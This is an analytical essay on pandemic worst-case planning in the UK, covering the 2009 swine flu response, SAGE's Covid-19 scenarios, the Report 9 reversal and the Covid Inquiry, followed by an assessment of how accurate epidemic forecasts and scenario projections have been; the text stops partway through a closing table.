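Swine flu, a new strain of H1N1 influenza, reached Britain in April 2009. By 27 April, Mexico had reported 149 deaths among 878 cases, a case fatality rate of 17 per cent, although laboratories had confirmed only 18 of the deaths as swine flu. Officials had written Britain's pandemic plan mainly with a severe bird flu in mind, and it allowed for between 55,500 and 750,000 deaths.

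Dame Deirdre Hine, a physician, later reviewed the response for the four British health ministers. Her report, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), describes how the government published new planning figures three times as evidence arrived.

| | Share of population falling ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 16 July 2009 | 30% | 65,000 |
| Worst case, 3 September 2009 | 30% | 19,000 |
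| Worst case, 22 October 2009 | 12% | 1,000 more |
| Recorded by 18 March 2010 | About 1% | 457 |

The July figure, 142 times the recorded toll, was 19 million cases multiplied by a fatality rate of 0.35 per cent, the top of the range that SAGE then thought possible. In September SAGE lowered the top of that range to 0.1 per cent. The October revision reflected both fewer expected cases and an even lower fatality rate, since the drop from 30 to 12 per cent falling ill would alone have reduced projected deaths only to about 7,600. The last worst case was fairly close, with about 320 deaths after the end of October, a third of the number it allowed for.

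The early figures were too high mainly because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. Many infections were too mild for doctors to notice, and many people, especially those over 60, already had some immunity. In its October planning guidance, the UK Government (2009) explained that it had started with very little data and had since learned from UK cases and from winter in the southern hemisphere. Hine reports that after the first wave, modellers forecast the second very accurately. The government never used those forecasts in public, because it was still focused on worst cases.

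Officials also made the scenario extreme by combining several worst-case figures. Hine heard complaints that each figure was a reasonable worst case alone, but that all of them together were very unlikely. If three independent quantities each have a one in twenty chance of being as bad as assumed, the chance that all three are is one in 8,000. In a real pandemic the quantities are not fully independent, so the true chance would be higher, but nobody calculated it. Some news reports nevertheless gave the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. Hine recommended that health departments reconsider the term "reasonable worst case", but SAGE was still using it in 2020.

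The pandemic was also less mild than the gap between 65,000 and 457 suggests, because many of the dead were young. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* reports an estimate that more years of life were lost than in a normal influenza season, but fewer than in the 1968 pandemic.

### Was the 2009 response an error?

Williams (2010), reporting on the review for Public Finance, puts the total cost to the public sector at £1.2 billion. Of this, £655 million went on preparing for a pandemic in general, including stockpiles that remained available afterwards. The response to swine flu cost £587 million, of which about £505 million went on vaccines, antiviral drugs and other medicines.

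The largest purchase was vaccine, and the worst case of 65,000 deaths did not cause it. Ministers agreed in principle on 17 June to buy enough for the whole population, and signed contracts for 132 million doses on 26 June, three weeks before they published that figure. They acted on a general fear of a severe pandemic and on scientific advice that each person would need two doses. Trials showed in October that one dose was enough for most people. Of the two manufacturers, Baxter had accepted a clause that let the government cancel, but GlaxoSmithKline had refused, so the government had to negotiate that order down from 90 million doses to just under 35 million. Hine therefore recommended more flexible contracts, which limit the cost of a false alarm even if the forecast is wrong.

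The government's economic appraisal valued a saved life at £1.6 million. At that value, the response had to save about 370 lives to cover its cost, leaving aside the benefit of preventing illness. With 457 recorded deaths, it would have had to prevent about 45 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. This is unlikely, because vaccination began only on 21 October, after the first wave. But 370 lives is less than 1 per cent of the 65,000 deaths in the worst-case scenario, so when ministers placed the orders, even a small chance of a severe pandemic was enough to justify them.

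Hine similarly called the response "proportionate and effective" while accepting that nobody can know how many lives it saved. The microbiologist Mark Fielder, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the independent review*, also thought the government had to react strongly while it knew so little about the virus.

The financial accounts leave out some drawbacks of the response. The attempt to slow the virus in May and June took more staff than planners had expected, and skilled people met flights from Mexico when they could have done more useful work. Some of the people Hine interviewed felt that officials were at times fitting the response to the plan instead of to the virus.

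Hine concluded that ministers have two options early in a pandemic. They can prepare for a severe outbreak and scale back if evidence shows it is mild, but this is expensive and takes staff away from other patients. Or they can prepare for what seems likely and scale up if necessary, which is usually cheaper but may leave hospitals overwhelmed. Hine did not say which is better but wanted ministers to choose consciously.

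The review also showed that a country can adopt a worst case without preparing for it. In May 2009 officials found gaps in plans for handling the dead if 210,000 to 315,000 people died, and larger gaps if 750,000 did. By August every region in England and Wales could cope with 65,000 deaths. The government then told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 by the end of 2010, less than half of its worst case.

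### The scenario for Covid-19

SAGE adapted its first Covid-19 scenario from the one for influenza. It assumed that 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus within about nine weeks, that half would have symptoms and that 1 per cent of those infected would die. The result was about 520,000 excess deaths within three months. A draft of 4 March 2020 also included the assumption that there would be no effective treatment or vaccine before the end of the epidemic. SAGE removed that line two days later, but Birch argues that the assumption continued to guide its strategy.

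SAGE was also pessimistic about what a government could do. In February it advised that contact tracing would no longer be useful once the virus was spreading steadily in Britain. It expected restrictions to be imposed once, for 13 to 17 weeks depending on the measure. It assumed that half of households would comply with quarantine, and warned that even this might be optimistic.

However, SAGE was optimistic about the speed of the epidemic. It assumed an R0 of 2.4 and a doubling time of four to six days. A study in *The Lancet* had already estimated R0 at 2.7, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had put it between 4.7 and 6.6. SAGE also expected surveillance to reveal an epidemic 9 to 11 weeks before its peak.

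Both of these assumptions were wrong. SAGE's modelling subgroup did not report until 2 March that sustained transmission in Britain was highly likely. Later modelling that Birch cites puts total infections in England at 20,000 to 28,000 on that day and at 1.9 to 2.3 million on 23 March, when the lockdown began. At the midpoints of these ranges, infections doubled about every 3.3 days. If they had doubled every five days, as SAGE assumed, there would have been about 440,000 by 23 March, roughly a fifth as many.

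### The fear of an autumn wave

Until the middle of March, SAGE preferred to slow the epidemic without stopping it. On 5 March it supported isolating people with symptoms together with their households and then, about two weeks later, isolating elderly and vulnerable people. It did not recommend school closures or general distancing. A paper that SAGE discussed on 10 March called a subset of the available measures "ideal", because using all of them would make a second wave more likely.

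A sketch in the same paper illustrates the reasoning. One curve shows moderate measures, with a low, broad peak over the summer. The other shows very strict measures, with almost no infections in spring and a huge wave in autumn. The SIR model also produces this later wave if the strict measures end for good, because almost everyone is still susceptible. Hospitals are also busier in autumn and winter. The moderate strategy would let enough people catch the virus to reach herd immunity by summer, although Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, denied that herd immunity was the aim.

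SAGE was planning for a worst case in which the government suppressed the virus in spring and then had no means left to stop it in autumn. Its critics were worried about a different worst case.

### What *Report 9* changed

On 16 March 2020 SAGE discussed *Report 9*, in which Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". Two days later SAGE advised closing schools, which shut on 20 March.

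SAGE had already written in February that demand for hospital beds would probably exceed supply well before the peak. *Report 9* then plotted demand for critical-care beds against actual capacity and showed an eightfold shortage under moderate measures. This may have surprised some SAGE members, since a slide that Vallance presented on 12 March had shown no shortage. But Birch doubts that the graph alone explains the sudden change of advice.

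Birch thinks a new policy option was more important. Ferguson and colleagues modelled measures that a government could lift, then reimpose whenever cases rose again, with schools closed for about two thirds of the time over at least 18 months. Birch found no earlier official document that treated such a policy as a realistic possibility, although Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, said officials had discussed something similar informally on 13 March.

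The deaths projected in *Report 9* show how much difference this made. The table assumes that a second wave in a population with almost no immunity would be as deadly as the first.

| Strategy | Deaths if no vaccine arrives | Deaths if a vaccine arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the epidemic now | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Suppress once, with no later measures | 510,000 | 8,700 to 39,000 |
| Suppress, with later measures possible | About 250,000 | 8,700 to 39,000 |

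If a government can suppress the virus only once, suppression has the worst possible outcome, so a planner who looks only at the worst case will choose to slow the epidemic. A planner who minimises average deaths would choose suppression only if the chance of a vaccine arriving in time were above about 55 per cent. But if the government can reimpose measures, it can suppress the virus now and still slow the epidemic later if no vaccine arrives. Suppression's worst outcome is then about the same as slowing the epidemic immediately, apart from the added strain of a winter wave, and its best outcome is far better. The table leaves out the economic and social harm from repeated restrictions.

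SAGE reversed its advice even though its worst case hardly changed. Ferguson and colleagues assumed the same R0 as SAGE and estimated 510,000 deaths without any measures, close to SAGE's 520,000.

New data may also have contributed. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. This would explain why advisers became more urgent, and the new option explains why they stopped regarding strict measures as harmful.

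### Birch's diagnosis

Birch blames SAGE's reliance on a single set of worst-case assumptions, whereas other critics often accuse SAGE of too little precaution. Birch argues that the fear of a disastrous autumn was itself precautionary. Preparing for the worst case may leave a country unprepared for a milder one that calls for a completely different strategy. Letting the virus spread slowly may make sense if no vaccine, treatment or effective contact tracing will ever arrive, but if any of them will, it makes sense to keep infections low and wait.

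Worst-case planning did less harm in 2009 than in 2020 because the main decision in 2009 was how much vaccine to buy. A country that buys enough for a severe pandemic also has enough for a mild one, so it loses only money if the pandemic turns out to be mild. In 2020 SAGE used the worst case to choose between strategies, and infections resulting from a wrong choice could not be reversed.

Birch is right about the strategy, but SAGE's assumptions about R0 and surveillance do not fit the claim that it was precautionary enough. A more pessimistic view of how fast the virus was spreading would have made the delay in early March much harder to defend, whichever strategy SAGE preferred. Birch recognises the problem and proposes a "globally pessimistic scenario", which uses the most pessimistic scientifically serious estimate for every quantity.

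Birch would use that scenario only to show how bad things could become, for example when ordering protective equipment. It should not determine strategy, because it is very unlikely and would include such poor compliance that no measure would seem worth trying. Advisers should instead look for policies with acceptable results across many scenarios, and tell ministers in which circumstances their recommendation would lead to serious regret. In early March, SAGE would have had to warn that slowing the epidemic could lead to tens of thousands of deaths that earlier suppression would have prevented.

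Birch admits that planners cannot allow for everything. A vaccine might arrive, but so might a more dangerous variant, and a country might then regret having built up so little immunity. No policy works well in all of these cases, so advisers have to set some possibilities aside, and Birch asks them to say openly which ones.

Birch's last proposal is that advisers should normally describe options to ministers without recommending one, because voters can hold ministers, but not scientists, to account. In a grave emergency, advisers may tell ministers what to do if they have good reason to believe that only one policy can avert a catastrophe. By this standard, the call for suppression on 16 March was legitimate, but the advice of 5 March was not, because it rested on too narrow a set of options.

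The feared winter wave did come, and the official death toll rose from 41,650 on 1 September 2020 to 124,288 on 1 March 2021. Birch answers this objection by arguing that the wave was still far too small to produce herd immunity, since another followed in summer 2021 despite mass vaccination. The total by March 2021 was only about half of the 250,000 deaths that Ferguson and colleagues projected for the strategy of slowing the epidemic. That comparison depends on their model, but only a large error would reverse it.

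### Critics and defenders of *Report 9*

The philosopher Robert Northcott argued that the assumptions behind *Report 9* were too tentative to justify such a drastic recommendation, as did the philosopher Eric Winsberg and his colleagues. Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White published a reply to Winsberg's group. Birch defends suppression by arguing that the case for it never depended on one model. Several other models projected overwhelmed hospitals, and news reports from Wuhan and Lombardy showed hospitals that already were.

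The critics are right to question the precise numbers. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) argue that official communication tended to overstate the risk of Covid-19 and understate the risks of the restrictions. They also criticise epidemic models for leaving out most of the variation between individuals, which usually makes an uncontrolled epidemic look larger than it would be. However, the earlier advice against suppression relied on the same kind of model and equally uncertain assumptions, and only the decision to let the virus spread was irreversible.

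### The worst case of September 2020

Officials wrote a new reasonable worst case in the summer of 2020. It stayed confidential until *The Spectator* published a leaked copy on 29 October. In this scenario, infections would double by the end of August and again in early September, and the government would then respond promptly and effectively, with unspecified measures that brought the reproduction number down to about 1.

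On 21 September 2020 SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures, including a short lockdown, a ban on mixing between households and the closure of bars and restaurants. The government adopted only one, advice to work from home, and added milder steps such as limiting weddings to 15 people. Cases kept rising, and at the end of October the government announced a second national lockdown.

SAGE's modellers had agreed this scenario with ministers and the Cabinet Office. Birch objects to ministers deciding how well measures will work, though not to their describing which measures they are willing to take. The scenario was also of little use for hospital planning, because it did not allow for the government acting too late, which was a likely way for things to go badly.

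### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on preparedness, *Module 1*, in July 2024. The report compares the reasonable worst-case scenarios in official risk assessments from 2014, 2016 and 2019. The Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range.

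The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, the *Module 2 Report* of November 2025, examined government decisions during the pandemic. In a statement on the report, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 a "lost month" and criticised all four UK governments for failing to anticipate or plan for a lockdown. The inquiry found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It also rejected the argument that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, concluding that ministers had no other choice by then.

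The Inquiry estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 23,000, or 48 per cent. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" this. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah agreed that the word was too definitive and said the main report used more careful language. He defended the conclusion, which rested on all of the evidence and not only on the model.

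The 48 per cent reduction is smaller than simple exponential growth would suggest. If infections had continued to double every 3.3 days, they would have more than quadrupled in a week, and locking down a week earlier would have prevented over three quarters of the deaths. A 48 per cent reduction implies that infections slightly less than doubled between 16 and 23 March, which fits the regulator's understanding that the modellers had allowed for that week's voluntary restrictions.

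Those restrictions may have done even more than the modellers assumed. Wood and colleagues point out that Covid-19 deaths had peaked by 10 April, several days earlier than policymakers expected. If deaths came about three weeks after infection, new infections peaked around 20 March, before the lockdown began. In that case an earlier lockdown would still have saved lives, but probably fewer than 23,000. People's own caution and the advice of 16 March would already have begun to suppress the virus, which would not support SAGE's original strategy.

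### Planning since the Inquiry

The first lesson for future emergencies in the Inquiry's second report, as reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), is that planners must anticipate multiple scenarios and consider the short and long term together. Birch reaches a similar conclusion but puts less blame on slow decisions than the Inquiry does.

The National Risk Register, the government's public list of major threats, still uses a single pandemic scenario. In the 2023 edition, up to half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die, which is the 2011 influenza scenario applied to a larger population. The scenario assumes no countermeasures, so hospitals can use it to estimate how many beds they might need, but it cannot help ministers decide whether to suppress a virus.

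The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (March 2026) broadly accepts the second report's 19 recommendations. Officials have rewritten the central guide to crisis management, drafted operational plans for pandemics and other catastrophic risks, and promised to publish SAGE's papers and minutes in future emergencies "as and when appropriate". Most of these changes concern who attends meetings, who decides and what the public learns. None of the recommendations covers how officials should construct a worst case, so the government makes no specific commitment on it and says only that it has passed the report's other findings to its policy teams.

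## How accurate have epidemic projections been?

Forecasters have predicted Covid-19 and influenza fairly accurately a week or two ahead, especially when they combined many models. Their worst errors came when an epidemic was changing direction, and before a surge they usually predicted too few cases and deaths. Projections several months ahead have been much less reliable. Tail-risk estimates are harder to judge because the events that would test them are rare.

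### Forecasts, scenarios and warnings that work

A forecast describes what will happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, such as 80 per cent of people accepting a vaccine or nobody doing anything. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, a guide for American health departments, starts from this distinction. *Report 9*'s scenario projection of 510,000 British deaths assumed an epidemic without any measures, so the much lower toll of the first wave does not show that the model was wrong.

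*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that a dire prediction can make people change their behaviour so much that infections fall and the prediction looks wrong. This effect is real, but modellers could use it to excuse any projection that was too high. Ioannidis and colleagues said the "worst nightmare" would be scientists insisting that lockdowns explained the whole gap between predictions and outcomes. Comparing the outcome with the same model's projection for the measures people actually took shows whether people heeded the warning or the model was bad.

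### How to score them fairly

A forecaster usually gives a range, such as a 95 per cent prediction interval, which should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. Evaluators count how often it does, but a forecaster could pass this test with uselessly wide ranges. They therefore also use a score that penalises width. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, give it as

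score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

A lower interval score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95 per cent interval of 800 to 1,200 deaths. If 1,100 people die, the score is 400, the width of the interval. If 1,300 die, the score also includes a penalty of 40 for each of the 100 deaths above the interval, for a total of 4,400. A more cautious forecaster who gave 500 to 1,500 would score 1,000 in either case. The narrow interval scores better on average only if misses of this size happen less than 15 per cent of the time. The weighted interval score averages such scores over several intervals and includes the error of the median forecast. Evaluators then divide it by the score of a baseline that repeats the latest count, so a ratio below 1 means the forecast did better than the baseline.

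Scenario projections need more care to evaluate, because the conditions they assume almost never occur exactly. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between projection and outcome into the model's error under the conditions it assumed and the difference made by those conditions being wrong. The two can cancel out. Suppose a model projects 9,000 hospital admissions if 80 per cent of people accept a vaccine, but only 60 per cent do, and 9,000 admissions follow. If 80 per cent uptake would have led to 6,000 admissions, the projection was 50 per cent too high even though it matched the outcome.

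Howerton and Lessler describe three ways to isolate the model's own error. Evaluators can limit scoring to the scenarios that came close to reality, but they must decide how close is close enough. They can rerun the model with the real conditions in many places and study how its errors vary, but modellers must not use what they have learned since the original projections. Or they can use differences between places to estimate what would have happened under the assumed conditions. Howerton and Lessler prefer this last method where a good statistical model of the outcomes exists.

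### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have about 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. By the end of the epidemic, health authorities had counted roughly 28,600 cases in West Africa. Part of the gap arose because the modellers multiplied reported cases by 2.5 to allow for unreported ones. Without this adjustment the projection was about 550,000, around 20 times the final count.

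Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, defend the projection as a warning that helped bring about a massive international response. Frieden was then the CDC's director. In the model, peak cases roughly tripled with each month of delay, and the epidemic began to decline once about 70 per cent of patients were in effective isolation and burials were safe.

The same model projected what would happen if countries acted. For Liberia, it projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases by 21 January 2015, and 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. The lower figures appear to be reported cases and the higher ones an allowance for underreporting, so the projection was only 10 to 20 per cent too high. This result supports the model much more strongly than the 1.4 million projection counts against it. But the check is partly circular, because Frieden and Damon did not independently measure whether isolation rose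 as the scenario assumed. They inferred it from how closely the real epidemic matched the projected curve.

The projection that assumed no action is harder to defend. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, report that the model projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October 2014, but the actual number was 6,525. They estimated that admitting patients to treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases, about a seventh of the gap. Safer care in the community, changes in behaviour and errors in the model would have to account for the rest. The estimate of 2,244 also came from the same model.

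Researchers disagreed at the time about where the West African Ebola epidemic was heading. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, showed that different models gave different answers for Liberia. *Understanding Ebola* lists estimates of R0 for Sierra Leone from 1.4 to 2.53, and this wide range makes any projection of unchecked growth over several months very uncertain.

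### Covid-19 forecasts up to four weeks ahead

The CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect weekly forecasts. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the hub held over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. Teams submitted forecasts before they knew the outcome, so nobody could select only the successful ones afterwards.

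In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models that forecast weekly deaths in each state up to four weeks ahead. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. One model was an ensemble that combined all the eligible forecasts.

| Model | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Error relative to the baseline |
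|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 90% | 0.61 |
| Best individual model | 93% | 0.63 |
| Median of the 26 individual models | 78% | 0.89 |
| Baseline | 88% | 1.00 |

The typical model was more accurate than the baseline, but outcomes fell outside its 95 per cent interval 22 per cent of the time instead of the expected 5 per cent. The baseline's interval contained the outcome more often than the intervals of 24 of the 26 individual models did. One explanation for the models' overconfidence, offered by Thorén and Gerlee, is that an interval covers only the uncertainty within the chosen model, and a model with few parameters tends to give narrow intervals whether or not it is right.

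Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Errors in four-week forecasts were about 76 per cent larger than in one-week forecasts. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Most of the increase came from predicting too few deaths, because the models did not allow enough for new surges.

Forecasts were too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, even the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than 80 per cent of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95 per cent, but only because they were very wide.

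Forecasts of cases were less accurate than forecasts of deaths, which are easier to predict because they follow cases by some weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals and governments most needed forecasts, 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome less than half the time.

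*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reaches a harsher conclusion. About two thirds of the case models it covers were no more accurate than assuming that cases would stay the same, and ensembles did no better than other approaches. The study measured average percentage error, which ignores the forecasts' stated uncertainty intervals. This measure also penalises high forecasts more than low ones, because a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, while one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. It is therefore a poor guide for planners who fear a surge, but the result does confirm that many models added little to the latest case count.

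### Projections over several months

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams for projections 12 to 52 weeks ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios, made by combining a low and a high value for each of two unknowns, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 14 rounds that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022.

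Data were available to check 19 of the unknowns, and for 14 of them the real value lay between the low and high values. But in half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios did not include became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The Omicron variant made one further round obsolete before the hub could publish it. Across all scenarios, only 31 per cent of the projected weeks were close enough to reality to score.

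In those weeks the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained about 79 per cent of outcomes, compared with about 40 per cent for the typical individual model. The ensemble's error was 39 to 58 per cent smaller than that of a baseline that assumed no change, but 41 to 104 per cent larger than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, which had the advantage of much newer data. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the most realistic scenarios afterwards may have made the projections look more accurate than they were.

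The ensemble was poor at predicting surges. Its middle projection identified only 24 per cent of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising. A more cautious planner who used the upper end of the range would have caught 46 per cent of them but had more false alarms, because the share of predicted increases that happened would have dropped from 45 to 38 per cent.

Projections could be poor even when the scenarios were realistic. In two rounds, the teams assumed a realistic range for how easily the Delta variant spread but still missed the timing and size of its wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast and people became less cautious when cases were low in early summer. Projections for the first Omicron wave were much better, probably because the teams had early data from South Africa and people's behaviour was fairly stable.

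### Influenza and more recent seasons

Influenza forecasts show the same pattern with a familiar disease. The CDC combines forecasts from about 30 teams into an ensemble by taking their median. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) scored the ensemble's national forecasts of hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead.

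| Season | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval | Outcomes inside the baseline's 95% interval | Ensemble's error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 81% | 64% | 0.70 |
| 2023–24 | 91% | 85% | 0.74 |
| 2024–25 | 92% | 71% | 0.56 |

Individual models were less dependable than the ensemble. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. Even the ensemble performed poorly when flu activity changed rapidly.

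Kennedy and colleagues evaluated the UK Health Security Agency's two-week forecasts for English hospitals in winter 2024–25. The agency's ensemble predicted the number of influenza admissions with 58 per cent less error than its individual models, but for Covid-19 the reduction was only 2 per cent. The researchers then reran the models and tried every combination of three. On average, these small ensembles beat the agency's own Covid-19 ensemble, although the agency could not have used them at the time because some of the models did not yet exist. Some combinations were better at predicting the number of admissions and others at predicting whether admissions would rise or fall, so a hospital manager and a health minister might need different ones.

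Longer projections still miss the shape of epidemics. *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024* (Bi, Bandekar and colleagues, 2025) projected anything from a 31 per cent fall to a 55 per cent rise in combined admissions, depending on variants and vaccination. The projections captured the joint peak of the three diseases but not the several waves of Covid-19. *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* covers long-range British projections from a single model. The model's earlier projections of Covid-19 deaths were too low by a factor of two, but those for the year to October 2024, when the disease was far more settled, were within 20 per cent.

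### Does combining models hide the extremes?

Combining models improves the average score, but it can remove a warning that only one model gives. Suppose nine teams forecast that next month's deaths will not exceed 2,000 and a tenth forecasts between 10,000 and 20,000. If an ensemble takes the median of the teams' upper limits, its own upper limit will be no higher than 2,000. If it instead averages the teams' whole distributions with equal weight, it will show a 10 per cent chance of at least 10,000 deaths.

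The Scenario Modeling Hub used the second method because it preserves disagreement between models. Starting with its fourth round, the Hub dropped the highest and lowest values before combining the rest. This made the ensemble more accurate on average, but in the example it would also remove the tenth team's warning.

Lone outliers are usually wrong, so dropping them improves the score. In 2022–23, Frutos and colleagues found that influenza ensembles using a weighted mean, which outliers can shift, performed worse than the baseline at national level. But in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes, a weighted mean was the best method, with 20 per cent less error than the median. During that winter's rise it predicted more admissions than the median did and was more accurate. Planners concerned about the tail should therefore look at the individual forecasts as well as the ensemble.

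For all but one of the models that Cramer and colleagues scored, the average error was larger than the median error, so a few large misses accounted for much of the average. This partly reflects the size of the waves, because the error score rises with the number of deaths, and deaths were highest during surges. Wave size does not, however, explain the low coverage during growth. These evaluations mostly concern 95 per cent intervals and provide very little evidence about outcomes with a probability of one in a thousand.

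### The list of failures

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) listed 13 reasons why forecasting for Covid-19 had failed. The table groups these reasons and compares them with the later evaluations.

| Reason given | What the evaluations found |
|---|---|
| Poor data, both for estimating lethality and for tracking deaths | Partly confirmed. Most models coped with irregular death reports, but the evaluations start after the first estimates of lethality |
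| Assuming that everyone mixes equally | Not tested directly. Models of transmission and purely statistical ones were both among the best |
| Small errors that grow exponentially | Confirmed. Errors grew with distance, and small differences in assumptions about waning immunity changed some projections greatly |
| Weak evidence about the effect of measures | Untested, because Howerton and colleagues lacked data on restrictions |
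| Ignoring age and illness, and looking at only a few outcomes | Still true of the hubs, which forecast cases, admissions and deaths |
| Secrecy, coding errors and unstable simulations | Partly addressed. The Forecast Hub published every forecast but did not require teams to share code |
| Lack of expertise, and groupthink | Not tested, though models often disagreed widely |
| Selective reporting of extreme forecasts | Not a problem in the hubs, which kept every submission |

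Their examples are mostly forecasts that were too high. New York's governor prepared to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April 2020 the state had 18,569 Covid-19 patients in hospital. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital projected over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Georgia did reopen, so people heeding the warning can explain this error only if they stayed very cautious voluntarily.

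The larger evaluations do not support the idea that models generally exaggerate. Cramer and colleagues found that models lost more points for predicting too few deaths than too many. Even in the examples Ioannidis and colleagues chose, one team's projections of intensive-care beds for New York were at first too high and later too low, and its projections for New Jersey also became too low. The two sets of evidence cover different periods. The Forecast Hub's evaluation begins in late April 2020, when the first wave was already declining, so it can't show whether the models that influenced the first lockdowns were sound.

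Ioannidis and colleagues also found that forecasts varied widely in early June 2020, when eight models predicted between 2,419 and 11,190 American deaths for a week about three weeks later. The actual number was about 3,600, based on the daily average of 516 they later reported. This was within the range, but a planner who relied on one model could have overestimated deaths by a factor of about three.

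### How to test an estimate of the tail

Evaluators could also score an extreme-value estimate as a forecast if it specified a threshold, a period and the events that count. For example, it could give the probability that at least one epidemic will kill 10 million people in the next 20 years. Cirillo and Taleb's curve gives the share of epidemics reaching 1,000 deaths that should go on to pass any higher toll, but it gives no probability over a period because they did not estimate how often epidemics start.

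Their list already allows a rough test of that kind. Under Corral's log-normal curve, about 75 per cent of epidemics that reach 1,000 deaths should pass 11,000, but only two of the 11 epidemics on the list since 2008 did. The curve gives a less than one in 5,000 chance of so few, even though Corral fitted it to a list that includes those 11. As Corral argued, the likely reason is that older records miss many small epidemics. A test on new epidemics would therefore mostly measure changes in record-keeping unless it counted only epidemics too large to have been missed in any century.

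Estimates of how often severe pandemics occur can take more than a century to test. Marani and colleagues' corrected figures imply a pandemic of Covid-19's recorded intensity every 129 years, while Madhav and colleagues' simulations imply one as deadly as Covid-19 about every 40. Rejecting the 40-year estimate at the usual 5 per cent level would take about 120 years without such a pandemic. But if the 129-year estimate were right, there would still be a 61 per cent chance of at least one in that time, so the test would probably fail to reject the 40-year estimate.

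Past epidemics do not help much either. Marani and colleagues fitted their curve to epidemics before 1946, so later ones can be used to check it. The 75 years to 2020 contained one pandemic of roughly that intensity, or two if the influenza of 1957 counts. Their estimate implies about 0.6 in that time and the simulations about 1.9. Both figures are too close to the record to be ruled out, and medicine changed so much after 1945 that even a clear mismatch would not have shown that the curve was wrong.

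Testing the shape of the far tail would take much longer. An epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths has a 0.38 per cent chance of killing a billion people under the power law and a 0.25 per cent chance under the log-normal. Telling the two curves apart reliably by counting billion-death epidemics would require roughly 10,000 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths. The list contains about one epidemic a year since 2008, so at that rate the test would take about 10,000 years, and between 25 and 40 of the epidemics would each have killed a billion people.

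Researchers can get quicker answers by testing the method on artificial lists of epidemics, as Corral did, instead of testing the estimate. They can also use the existing list of 72 epidemics to compare how well different curves fit. Ioannidis and colleagues doubt that the generalized Pareto curve fits any better than a gamma distribution fitted to the logarithms of the death tolls. A better fit would still not show which curve is right for tolls larger than any on the list.

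## Which decisions suit each method?

Planners make different decisions at different stages of a pandemic, and each method needs information that is available at only some of those stages. Before an outbreak, planners know roughly how often severe pandemics occur but nothing about the next pathogen. Once an epidemic is under way, they can estimate how fast the disease spreads and whom it kills, which are inputs a transmission model needs.

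| Decision | What planners know | Most useful method |
|---|---|---|
| How much to spend before an outbreak | Roughly how often severe pandemics occur | Estimates of the tail |
| Whether to act in the first weeks | The early growth rate, and little about severity | Tail-focused planning, using cheap and reversible measures |
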